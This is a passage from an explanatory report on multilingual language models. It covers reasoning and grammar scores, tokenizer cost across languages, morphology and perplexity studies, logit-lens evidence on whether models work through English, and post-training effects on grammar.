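Three models did much worse on grammar with reasoning, although their translations improved. Mistral Small 4's score fell from 0.06 to −0.22, Mistral Medium 3.5's from 0.03 to −0.23, and Grok 4.20's from 0.20 to −0.03. Answer format did not cause the drop. With reasoning, Grok often failed to begin with a plain "Yes" or "No", but a second model recovered its intended answer every time. Burkert and colleagues conclude that reasoning made these models worse at judging grammar.

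The way the researchers chose the sentences allows another explanation, at least for the two Mistral models. Without reasoning, both scored close to zero, as a model would if it were almost guessing. If a model starts to judge sentences as the panel models did, its score will fall below zero on sentences the panel misjudged, even if it gets better at ordinary ones. The 541 ordinary sentences could settle the question, but the researchers didn't run any of these three models on them.

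More expensive runs also tended to score higher, more so in translation (rank correlation 0.71) than in grammar (0.44). The most expensive grammar run, by Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, cost about $240 and scored 0.17, while Gemini 3.5 Flash with minimal reasoning scored 0.19 for about 23 cents.

### What a message costs in each language

M-GATE also measures how many tokens each language needs, which affects what users pay. Burkert and colleagues sent each model all the grammar sentences in a language as one message and divided the number of characters by the number of tokens. The columns for individual languages show how many times more tokens per character each needs than English does with the same tokenizer:

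| Tokenizer | Characters per token in English | German | Chinese | Khmer | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini, Gemma) | 4.4 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5) | 4.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4.5 and 4.6) | 4.2 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4.7 and 4.8) | 3.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Mistral and NVIDIA | 4.6 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 13.1 | 10.8 |

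Google's tokenizer never uses more than 3.4 times as many tokens for another language as for English. The same Khmer text takes about six times as many tokens with Mistral's tokenizer as with Google's.

A low multiplier doesn't always mean that a language takes few tokens, because each multiplier is relative to the tokenizer's own English. The Khmer multiplier fell from 4.7 in Claude 4.5 and 4.6 to 3.5 in Claude 4.7 and 4.8 only because the newer tokenizer is less efficient in English. Dividing the English figure by the multiplier gives about 0.89 characters of Khmer per token for both tokenizers.

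Comparing tokens per character exaggerates how many more tokens Chinese needs than English, because Chinese uses fewer characters to say the same thing. "The children played in the yard until dinner was ready" has 55 characters with its full stop, and a Chinese translation, 孩子们在院子里玩，直到晚饭做好。, has 16. At the average rates for OpenAI's tokenizer, the English takes about 11.5 tokens and the Chinese about 12.7. Chinese therefore uses 3.8 times as many tokens per character, but only about 1.1 times as many for the whole sentence. Khmer text is less compact than Chinese, so its per-character multiplier is closer to the real difference in tokens.

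The first studies of these costs date from 2023. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, by Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, analysed OpenAI's prices and results in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more for poorer results. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, by Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, examined the same problem. Developers can now use *TokEval* (2026), a set of tools that covers 31 languages, to check for this unfairness while they build a model. It includes a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to show how unevenly a tokenizer spreads its costs.

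*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) compares matched items across languages, which avoids the problem of compact scripts. Bengali took 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 4.5 times as many with Qwen2.5's and Mistral's. Yoruba took the most tokens with GPT-4o's even though it uses the Latin alphabet, so script isn't the only cause. Yoruba's accented letters and its rarity in training text may also matter.

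People who download an open model to avoid fees may therefore get slower answers, higher memory use and less room for a long conversation in their own language. This isn't inevitable. Google's Gemma is free to download and has the same efficient tokenizer as Gemini.

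## Does complex word structure make a language harder to learn? The Arnett and Bergen experiments

Models usually do worse in Turkish than in English. The cause could be grammar, since Turkish words can take several endings in a row, or a shortage of text, since the web holds much less Turkish than English. The two are hard to separate because, as Arnett and Bergen (2024) point out in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Western European languages tend to have plenty of text and simpler morphology, while many languages with rich morphology have little text. A correlation between quality and web share, like the one in M-GATE, therefore can't show which is responsible. The answer matters because developers can collect more Turkish text but can't simplify Turkish grammar.

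### Three earlier studies

Researchers usually approach the question by training small models from scratch, one for each language, and measuring how well each predicts text that it hasn't seen. They measure surprisal in bits:

surprisal = −log₂ P(text)

A word to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of three bits. Perplexity is the average surprisal per token expressed as a number of equally likely options, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing each token from eight such options. Lower is better for both measures.

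In *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (2018), Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues used European Parliament speeches in 21 languages, so that every model learned and predicted the same content. They divided the number of bits a model needed to predict each speech by the number of characters in its English version, because differences in spelling would otherwise distort the comparison. Czech *puč* and German *Putsch* both mean "coup" and sound alike. If models need the same number of bits to predict each word, German looks twice as easy per letter only because its word has six letters and the Czech word has three.

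To measure inflection, they counted the categories that each language's word forms distinguish, which gave 6 for English and 198 for Finnish. Languages with more categories were harder to predict, with a rank correlation of 0.59. When the researchers replaced every word with its dictionary form, the correlation vanished (−0.13). Finnish went from being harder to predict than English (1.05 versus 0.85 bits per English character) to being slightly easier (0.79 versus 0.83).

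They concluded that inflection caused the differences but left open how. The endings might carry extra information that no model could predict. Or the endings might be predictable, as when a verb ending repeats the number of its subject, and the models might have failed to learn the pattern. Only the second explanation would mean that the models were performing badly.

A year later, members of the same group could not reproduce the result. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, trained better-tuned models and added 106 Bible translations, for a total of 69 languages. In the parliamentary speeches, the correlation between difficulty and the number of categories fell to about 0.1 and was no longer significant. German was among the hardest languages, and Lithuanian, with 152 categories, was among the easiest.

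The best predictor of difficulty was the number of different word forms in the training text, at least for models that used tokens rather than single letters. But this number had a correlation of 0.69 with inflection in the parliamentary speeches, so Mielke and colleagues accepted that the original claim might be true.

Park, Steimel and colleagues (2020), in *Morphology Matters*, used 145 Bibles in 92 languages to test whether the way words are split affects how hard a language is to model. With the standard method, which merges frequent neighbouring pieces of text, the number of word forms in a language correlated with surprisal at 0.80. The correlation dropped to 0.50 with Morfessor, a program that looks for likely word parts, and to 0.19 with single letters. For seven languages, including Turkish and Finnish, they also used hand-written rules that split words at the boundaries between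 their meaningful parts, and these gave the best predictions in all seven. Rich morphology did make languages harder in this study, but part of the difficulty came from the tokenizer. All of these experiments used small LSTMs, and a Bible has only about 17,000 verses to train on, so the results may not carry over to modern models.

### The gap and three possible causes

Arnett and Bergen began by checking that the gap was real in newer models. They compared agglutinative languages such as Turkish with fusional ones, among which they count English. Fusional languages did better in three sets of results:

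- Daniela Gerz and colleagues' 2018 results for LSTMs in 50 languages, even after Arnett and Bergen corrected for the amount of training text.
- The scores of five families of multilingual models, including BLOOM and Llama 2, on reasoning and other tests.
- The perplexity of 1,989 small models in 252 languages. Each model knew only one language, and the researchers compared models that had learned from the same number of tokens.

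The small models give the clearest evidence because each was trained on one language, so languages did not share a model's capacity. The effect of language type was still modest once the analysis also included language family (p = 0.02).

Arnett and Bergen found the gap surprising because research suggests that children learn regular, transparent systems of endings early. They tested three possible causes: tokenizers might split agglutinative words in the wrong places, tokenizers might encode agglutinative languages less efficiently, or the models might have had less training text in those languages.

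### Where a tokenizer cuts a Turkish word

According to *Morpheus* (2026), which presents a tokenizer designed for Turkish, a single Turkish root can have hundreds of forms. A tokenizer can't store them all, so it has to split most of them. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) gives the example *evlerimizden* ("from our houses"), made up of *ev*, *-ler*, *-imiz* and *-den*.

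Arnett and Bergen developed a score called MorphScore to check such cuts. It usually depends on one boundary per word, between the stem and its endings. A word scores 1 if the tokenizer cuts there and 0 if it doesn't, wherever else it cuts. Words that the tokenizer leaves whole are excluded. The table applies this rule to six ways of cutting the word. The cut in the top row comes from Altinok, and the others are invented.

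| Tokens | MorphScore | Real boundaries found | Wrong cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ev · ler · imiz · den | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| ev · lerimizden | 1 | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| evler · imiz · den | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| evl · erim · izden | 0 | 0 of 3 | 2 |
| e · v · l · e · r · i · m · i · z · d · e · n | 1 | 3 of 3 | 8 |
| evlerimizden | not counted | – | – |

With the cuts in the top row, *imiz* is the same token in many words, so the model can learn once that it means "our". With *evl · erim · izden*, the ending is split across two tokens that also contain letters from the neighbouring endings, and the model has to learn such combinations separately.

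Agglutinative languages had higher MorphScores than fusional ones, averaging 66.3% and 53.3% across 11 languages of each type. They should have had lower scores if the gap came from tokenizers splitting words in the wrong places. Languages with higher scores did not have lower perplexity either. Luck seems to explain little of the difference in scores, although agglutinative words are longer and get more tokens, which could help a tokenizer hit the right boundary by chance. A regression on word length, tokens per word and language type explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

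Arnett and Bergen then tested tokenizer efficiency on translations of the same sentences in 63 languages. The agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens on average, but the number of tokens did not predict perplexity. The researchers also measured Rényi entropy, which shows how evenly a text uses the tokenizer's vocabulary. It was higher for the agglutinative languages (0.547 against 0.488), which they treated as a disadvantage. Entropy accounted for about 3% of the variation in perplexity and language type for 10%, so entropy could explain only a small part of the gap between language types.

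### The byte premium

The remaining possibility was the amount of text. Developers often measure training data in bytes, the units in which computers store text. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, a plain Latin letter takes one byte and a letter in another script takes at least two. The Georgian word for "book", წიგნი, has five letters of three bytes each, 15 bytes in total, while *book* takes four.

Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, call the resulting ratio the byte premium:

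byte premium = bytes for a text in a language / bytes for the same text in English

They calculated it for 1,155 languages from translated texts. It depends on the length of the text as well as on the script, which helps compact scripts like Chinese. Burmese has a premium of 5.10 and Georgian one of 4.34. Here is what that means for two datasets of the same size:

| | English | Georgian |
|---|---|---|
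| Size of the dataset | 1,000 MB | 1,000 MB |
| Byte premium | 1 | 4.34 |
| Equivalent amount of English | 1,000 MB | 1,000 / 4.34 ≈ 230 MB |
| Size needed to match 1,000 MB of English | 1,000 MB | 4,340 MB |

The Georgian dataset has less than a quarter of the content, although both files are equally large.

The developers of the Goldfish models adjusted for this by giving a language with a premium of 3, for example, three times as many bytes of text as English. Arnett and Bergen compared Goldfish models in 154 languages and found an average perplexity of 143.62 for the agglutinative languages and 132.63 for the fusional ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). They concluded that unequal amounts of data had caused most of the gap and that no type of word structure makes a language harder for a model to learn.

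### Problems with the conclusion

The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the test found no clear gap but didn't rule one out. The average perplexity of the agglutinative languages was still 8% higher, and a p-value of 0.077 means that chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in 13 tries if there were no real difference. (The published test statistic, 1.180, doesn't match this p-value, but 1.780 would, so it may be a misprint.)

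The byte premium also can't easily explain the gap in the 1,989 small models, because the researchers matched those by tokens, not bytes. Arnett and Bergen measured that agglutinative languages needed only 3.5% more tokens for the same content, so models trained on equal numbers of tokens had seen nearly equal amounts of content. For Turkish, the premium is probably small, because Turkish uses the Latin alphabet with a few extra two-byte letters.

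Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, found several other differences between the two sets of models. The Goldfish tokenizers had a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens instead of 32,000 and learned it from far more text. The languages also differed from test to test, and only three languages appeared in all three tests. To isolate the effect of the byte premium, Poelman and colleagues propose training two models in the same language with the same tokenizer, one on a fixed number of bytes and one on that number multiplied by the premium. They did not run this experiment.

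They also object to comparing perplexities across languages at all. The Spanish question *¿Sabe jugar al ajedrez?* can be translated as "Do you know how to play chess?" or "Can you play chess?" In their invented example, a Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on the original, while an English model has 22 on the longer translation and 18 on the shorter one, so which model looks better depends on the translator's choice.

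Token length matters too, because a longer token is usually harder to predict. In Arnett and Bergen's data, the average token had 3.25 characters in agglutinative languages and 2.92 in fusional ones. The Goldfish perplexities correspond to about 7.17 bits per token for agglutinative languages and 7.05 for fusional ones. Dividing by token length gives about 2.2 and 2.4 bits per character, so the agglutinative languages look easier by this measure. This calculation is rough, because the token lengths come from the earlier tokenizers and a character carries more information in some scripts than in others. But it shows that the direction of a gap this small can depend on the unit.

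### Does morphology still matter?

Poelman and colleagues think that it may. MorphScore ignores the boundaries between one ending and the next, which are the ones that agglutinative languages have most of. When they measured these in words with at least three parts, tokenizers missed them more often than the boundary after the stem:

| Language | Boundaries after the stem found | Boundaries between endings found |
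|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 71% | 44% |
| Finnish | 37% | 20% |
| Turkish | 33% | 28% |

Across all boundaries in 13 languages, neither agglutinative nor fusional languages did consistently better.

Poelman and colleagues also suggest a new explanation for the gap. In parliamentary speeches, they counted how many different tokens appear next to a given token inside words. The average was 2.1 in English, 4.0 in German and 7.1 in Finnish. Prediction should be harder when more continuations are possible and their probabilities are more even. This is plausible, but they did not check whether the counts predict how well models do. The counts also don't separate language types cleanly, since fusional Lithuanian (6.26) is almost level with agglutinative Estonian (6.27).

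Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025) tested the link between cuts and performance more widely in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, using a later version of MorphScore. This version penalised tokenizers for unnecessary cuts, since the original score rewarded splitting a word into single letters. They compared the new scores with the results of models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 3 on seven tasks, including MultiBLiMP. The placement of cuts explained at most 2.4% of the variation in results, and models did slightly worse where the cuts were better placed.

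This is evidence that splitting words better would not close the gap on its own, but the new version of the score still allows at most one prefix, one stem and one suffix, so it treats *-lerimizden* as a single ending. *MoirfEolas and CríochScore* (2026), a study of Irish tokenizers, notes the same weakness for languages like Turkish. The score also leaves out Arabic and Hebrew, which often change the vowels inside a word instead of adding an ending.

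Experiments on Turkish have had mixed results. Altinok describes a 2023 study by Erkaya and Güngör in which a tokenizer that kept endings whole gave small but consistent improvements. In another 2023 study, by Toraman and colleagues, a tokenizer based on word parts performed slightly worse than the standard ones. Kaya and Tantuğ found in 2024 that adding grammatical tags to the text generally made results worse, because the tags made it longer and the model could read only 512 tokens at a time. These results suggest that tokenizers matter somewhat for Turkish, but not enough to account for a large gap.

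### Plurals of invented words

A different kind of test measures whether a model has learned a rule. In the wug test, which researchers first used with children, a person has to give the plural of an invented noun such as "wug", which they cannot have memorised.

Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, ran such a test in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. They made up 30 nouns per language by changing the first consonant of real words, so "bottle" became "sottle". The prompt described one sottle in a garden, then a second, and asked for a single word to complete "Now there are two". They gave it to 40 native speakers of each language and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek, Mistral and BERT, an older model that fills gaps in text.

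Arnett and Bergen measured the complexity of a language's word structure by averaging two scores based on a database of grammatical features. One score reflects how much the language relies on endings, and the other how many distinctions it requires speakers to mark.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Complexity | Accuracy of people | Rank of the models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 | 0.29 | 84.8% | 2 |
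| Spanish | 488 | 0.41 | 95.7% | 1 |
| Greek | 12 | 0.49 | 94.8% | 3 |
| Catalan | 8 | 0.42 | 90.9% | 4 |

BERT got almost everything wrong. The other five models did about as well as people overall. In English they did significantly better than people, who made typing errors and sometimes wrote a real word, such as "computer" for "fomputer". Four models got every Spanish plural right.

The number of speakers predicted the models' accuracy better than complexity did, with an Akaike information criterion of 277.9 against 290.7 (lower values mean a better fit). The clearest comparison is between Spanish and Catalan, which are almost equally complex, but the models did much better in Spanish.

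But four languages are too few to establish a general pattern. The number of speakers is also only a stand-in for the amount of training text, and the researchers note that Catalan has a relatively strong presence online for its size. If the amount of text determined performance, Catalan might be expected to do better than its number of speakers suggests, yet it came last. Its spelling rules may be part of the reason. The plural of the invented word *fronja* is *fronges*, but both models and people often wrote *fronjes*. Invented English words like "sungus" also caused mistakes, with some models and people writing the plural as "sungi".

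The test also covers only the plural of single nouns. It shows that models can apply a regular rule to a new word, but not that they can make several words in a sentence agree.

### More places to make a mistake

Even if models could learn every language equally well, they could still make more grammatical errors in languages with more agreement slots, the places where a word has to agree with something. Suppose a model gives the correct form a probability of 98% in each slot. Each slot then adds −log₂ 0.98, or about 0.03 bits, to the surprisal. Four slots add about 0.12 bits, while an average token has a surprisal of about 7 bits in the Goldfish models. Having four slots per sentence instead of one would barely change perplexity.

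A reader would notice it, though. With independent choices, as in the example "I was tired and I went home", the share of sentences with at least one error is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of slots. The difference grows over a whole letter:

| Agreement slots per sentence | Sentences with an error | Letters of ten sentences with an error | Accuracy per slot needed for errors in only 2% of sentences |
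|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 18% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 33% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 55% | 99.5% |

To write sentences with equally few errors in both languages, the model has to make a quarter as many errors per slot in the language with four slots as in the language with one. It therefore needs to know the four-slot language's grammar better.

In real text, extra agreement can also help a model, as Mewes and colleagues suggest for German pronouns, although the models in MORPHOGEN did worse on sentences with several gendered words. Errors per slot are the fairer measure of what a model has learned, but errors per sentence affect the people who rely on its writing.

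## Working through English inside the model: the Llama 2 experiments

Too little training text can leave a model without a fact or a word form, but it doesn't explain why a model gets a question right in English and wrong in the local language, as often happened in INCLUDE 2.0. One possible cause is that a model trained mostly on English works out its answer in English and translates it at the end, which can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether something like this happens in Llama 2, an older family of models from Meta. English made up 89.7% of its training text and Chinese only 0.13%, though that was still 2.6 billion tokens.

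### Reading a guess from a middle layer

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 32 of them in the smallest Llama 2 and 80 in the largest. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adjusts that vector. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with a stored vector for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

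score of a token = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + h₃u₃ + …

probability of a token = e^score / (sum of e^score over all tokens)

Here h is the vector after the last layer and u is the token's stored vector. Because h has the same length in every layer, researchers can apply this step early, for example after layer 45 of 80. This method, called the logit lens, gives the next token the model would predict if it stopped there.

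To identify which language a guess is in, researchers need prompts whose next word is predictable and belongs to only one language. The token "an" is unsuitable because it is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues chose 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are a single token in both Chinese and English, and made similar lists for German, French and Russian. They used the words in three tasks: translating a word, repeating a word, and filling the gap in a short definition.

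### From *fleur* to 花

One translation prompt gives four French words with their Chinese equivalents, then the French *fleur* ("flower"), and stops where the Chinese word should come. The smallest Llama 2 correctly outputs 花, but in its middle layers the most likely token is the English "flower", although the prompt contains no English.

The largest model follows the same path. These are its averages when translating into Chinese:

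| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Likeliest version of the word |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

An entropy of 14 bits corresponds to about 16,000 equally likely tokens, and 1–2 bits to between two and four. The model therefore settles on a meaning around the middle layers and switches to Chinese only in the last ten.

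The definitions gave the same pattern. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English, but in the other languages English still came first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker when the vocabulary has a token for the whole word, so a tokenizer that splits a language's words into fragments may also push the model towards English.

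### English words or shared concepts

This result could mean that the model translates *fleur* into English and continues in English. It could also mean that the middle layers represent a concept of a flower that belongs to no language but lies closer to the English word, because the model saw so much English. The logit lens can't distinguish between these explanations because it only shows tokens.

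In an invented example, each vector has two numbers. The first represents the concept and the second represents the language, positive for English and negative for Chinese.

| | "flower" | 花 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored vector | (1.0, 1.0) | (0.8, −1.0) |
| Score if the middle-layer vector is (10, 0) | 10 | 8 |
| Probability | 88% | 12% |
| Score if the final vector is (10, −3) | 7 | 11 |
| Probability | 2% | 98% |

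The middle-layer vector has a language value of zero, but the logit lens still shows "flower" because the stored vector of the English word contains slightly more of the concept than the vectors of its translations.

Wendler and colleagues prefer this second reading. They found that until about layer 70, the vectors pointed mostly in directions that match no token in the vocabulary, which means much of what the middle layers hold isn't words in any language.

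Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, went further by changing the vectors. They gave Llama 2 one prompt that translates "book" from German to Italian and another that translates "lemon" from French to Chinese. Then they copied the last token's vector from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it wrote "lemon" in Italian, and at later layers it wrote "book" in Italian. The output language can thus change while the concept stays the same.

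The same researchers also replaced the vectors for a word with an average taken over several input languages, and the translations improved. If the model kept a separate concept for each language, averaging should have made the translations worse. This is strong evidence against separate concepts, but weaker evidence against the view that the model works through English, because averaging could also help if the model had already turned the words into English.

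Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) concluded in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make their main choices in English. They had four models write sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the middle layers. In Mandarin, this happened for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23, the most multilingual of the four. Most of the words that did have an English equivalent there were nouns and verbs. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, *eau*, *lac* and *soleil* appeared in the middle layers as "water", "lake" and "sun", but no English equivalent appeared for *du* and *le*.

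Schut and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a vector for a topic, such as animals, to push the model towards it. Vectors built from English sentences worked better than vectors built from sentences in the language of the text. They argue that all languages would have worked equally well if the model's concept space were truly universal. The result rules out a universal space in that sense, but a shared space that leans towards English would give the same result.

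*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) gives a cleaner test by studying a small GPT-2-type model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its middle layers still responded to the same things in several languages, while its early and late layers were mostly specific to one, so a shared middle stage doesn't need English. The evidence favours the view that models use concepts shared across languages but lean towards whichever language dominates the training text.

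### Number and gender features

English words would be a poor way to represent grammar such as gender, because "table" has no gender and "tired" has no feminine form. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for grammatical information in the middle layer of two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Aya 23, in 23 languages. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a vector down into a few features that people can often interpret. One feature might be active on plural nouns and another on past-tense verbs.

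For each language, they trained simple classifiers to detect properties such as number, gender and tense from the model's vectors, and listed the 32 features that mattered most to each classifier. The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. When the researchers removed every feature that two or more languages shared, the accuracy of the classifiers for Llama 3 fell to 61%, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%.

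In translations between English, French, German and Turkish, turning up a single feature often changed the model's output, for example from a singular to a plural. It didn't always work, and some attempts produced gibberish. The autoencoder learned its features from mostly English text. It could reproduce the vectors of other languages well, but may have missed features specific to those languages.

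*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) supports the main finding with evidence from four models and 15 languages. The models used mechanisms shared across languages for subject-verb agreement in number and for the gender of pronouns. But in the model trained without English, the parts that handle words like "the" stayed largely specific to each language. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) cites earlier work that found gender information carries over best between languages with similar gender categories. French should therefore help a model with Spanish more than with German, which has a third gender.

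### Newer models

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, ran copying experiments on three more recent base models. They collected items that a model handled well in one language and badly in another, and copied the last token's vector from the successful prompt into the failing one. As a control, they copied a vector from an unrelated item. These are the layers at which each effect began:

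| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Final target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

At layer 16 of Gemma, the unrelated vector switched the output to English just as well as the matching one. At layer 17, only the matching vector helped with the content. On reading questions that the model had got wrong in one language and right in another, copying the matching vector raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while an unrelated one left it at about 26%. The preference for English thus behaves like a general setting rather than an English translation of the particular sentence. But the experiment changed only the last token's vector, and the model may have handled the content earlier at other tokens.

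How much English researchers find inside a model depends on how they measure it. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several methods to the same vectors in up to 12 models. The logit lens showed much more English than a method that matches each vector to the language whose typical vectors it most resembles. The two results differed most for moderately multilingual models, such as Llama 3.1, and less for Apertus, which is more multilingual. Nobody can observe a model's internal language directly, so there is no way to tell which method is right. Percentages like those of Schut and colleagues are therefore best used for comparing models.

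Outsiders can't inspect most commercial models this way. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, summarises Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar internal pathways for the same prompt in three languages. Outsiders can still observe related behaviour in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. According to *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), agents translate tasks into English and plan in it, and fewer than 1% of their responses complied with an instruction to reason in the task's language.

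### The translation barrier

If a model finds a concept before the word for it, its errors in weaker languages could arise in that last step. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated how often this happens in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*. They had the 8-billion-parameter versions of Aya 23 and Llama 3.1 translate 400 common words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. They then used the logit lens to check whether the right word appeared in a middle layer in any language except the source language.

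Suppose the right concept appears for 80 words out of 100, but the model writes the right word for only 40. Of its 60 failures, it found and then lost 40, so the share lost in the last step is 67%. In the other 20 cases, it never found the concept. The average shares were:

| Model | From Spanish | From Hindi | From Telugu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 71.6% | 59.6% | 17.5% | 49.6% |
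| Llama 3.1 | 68.0% | 58.2% | 52.1% | 59.4% |

Aya found the right concept for only 25.3% of the Telugu words, compared with 84.6% of the Spanish ones. This left few correct concepts that it could lose in the last step, so its low figure for Telugu doesn't mean that it wrote its answers well.

The models' accuracy depended heavily on the target language. They usually found the concept and wrote the right word when translating into German, Italian and Portuguese. They also often found the concept when translating into low-resource languages such as Tamil and Swahili, but were far less likely to write the right word. From Spanish into Marathi, 91.1% of Llama's failures came in the last step, where the model turns the concept into a word in the target language. A 70-billion-parameter Llama, tested on four language pairs, found the concept about as often as the smaller Llama and wrote the right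 word more often, but a large share of its failures still came in the last step.

English accounted for only 48.5% of the correct guesses in Llama's middle layers and 30.7% in Aya's, which also counts against the simple view that the models work through English. When translating Spanish *piso* ("floor") into Uzbek, one model produced a Persian word in its middle layers. When translating "animal" from Hindi to Turkish, a model guessed the Korean word with the Turkish plural ending *-lar*.

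These estimates are probably too high, especially for low-resource languages. The middle layers were counted as correct if they produced a right word in any of 35 languages, while the final answer had to match a list from Google Translate. The list averaged 9.8 accepted words per concept in German but only 1.7 in Swahili and 1.1 in Nepali, so a correct synonym would often count as a failure in Nepali but not in German. Catalan, with 1.4 accepted words, had Aya's highest share of failures in the last step (82.3%, when translating from Spanish), even though it is one of the languages closest to Spanish. The difference between high- and low-resource targets is probably real, since translation in M-GATE got worse in the same way, but the exact shares are uncertain.

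### Wrong answers and wrong endings

The translation barrier can explain some wrong answers in free text, where the model has to produce a name or a term. It can't explain much of the English gap on multiple-choice exams, because the model replies with a letter and doesn't have to translate its answer. The likelier problem there is in reading the question, as with Aya and Telugu.

Deliberately translating into English doesn't reliably help either. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) had a model translate a factual question into English, answer it and translate the answer back, but the model still did poorly because translation errors accumulated. In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), GPT and Gemini models answered better in the original language than in English translation, much like the commercial models in INCLUDE 2.0. If those models have an English-leaning middle stage, it doesn't seem to cause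 many wrong answers.

For agreement errors, the account is plausible but untested. If the middle layers represent "I was tired" much as English does, the speaker's gender has to reach the last layers separately, and a model that loses it might fall back on the masculine. But Bafna and colleagues used single dictionary words, which don't have to agree with anything. Brinkmann and colleagues kept only sentences in which Llama already got the grammar right for their translation experiments. They also found that some features with a strong effect on the classifiers had little effect on the model's writing.

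A direct test would take sentence pairs that a model gets wrong in MultiBLiMP and check whether the correct number or gender is present in its middle layers. If it is, the model loses the information before the output, as it does with Marathi words. Otherwise, the model never computed the agreement, and better training on that language's grammar would be the more promising remedy. Jumelet and colleagues list this kind of research among the possible uses of MultiBLiMP.

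## How training a model to be an assistant affects its grammar

Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models on MultiBLiMP and found that post-training lowered accuracy by about 3.3 points. People mostly use post-trained models, so the assistant they write to may be worse at grammar than its base model. In September 2026, Chen and Jumelet studied this loss in six families of downloadable models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with 23 sizes in total. They tested the base and post-trained versions of each size on 121,305 MultiBLiMP pairs, in which one sentence has correct agreement and the other has a single wrong form. Models that can reason step by step had to answer without doing so.

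### Four ways of asking

Researchers disagree about how to test a model's grammar, so Chen and Jumelet used four methods on the same pairs:

- Plain probability compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences, as MultiBLiMP normally does.
- The English cue makes the same comparison after a line such as "The following is a sentence in German."
- The native cue puts that line in the language itself, as in "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch." For 14 languages, mostly ancient or very small, the researchers had no full translation and used a shorter phrase.
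- The direct question shows the model both sentences, asks in English which one is correct, and accepts only "1" or "2" as an answer.

These are the average accuracies, in per cent, for the largest model in each family:

| Method | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain probability | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| English cue | 83.6 | 80.1 |
| Native cue | 84.0 | 80.6 |
| Direct question | 70.1 | 69.6 |

A cue adds about two points. The native cue adds only about half a point more than the English one, so most of the benefit seems to come from naming the language. Chen and Jumelet stress that native cues help most in languages with little text, but the gain there is still small. It averages 2.1 points for the post-trained models, or 2.8 without the languages that had makeshift cues.

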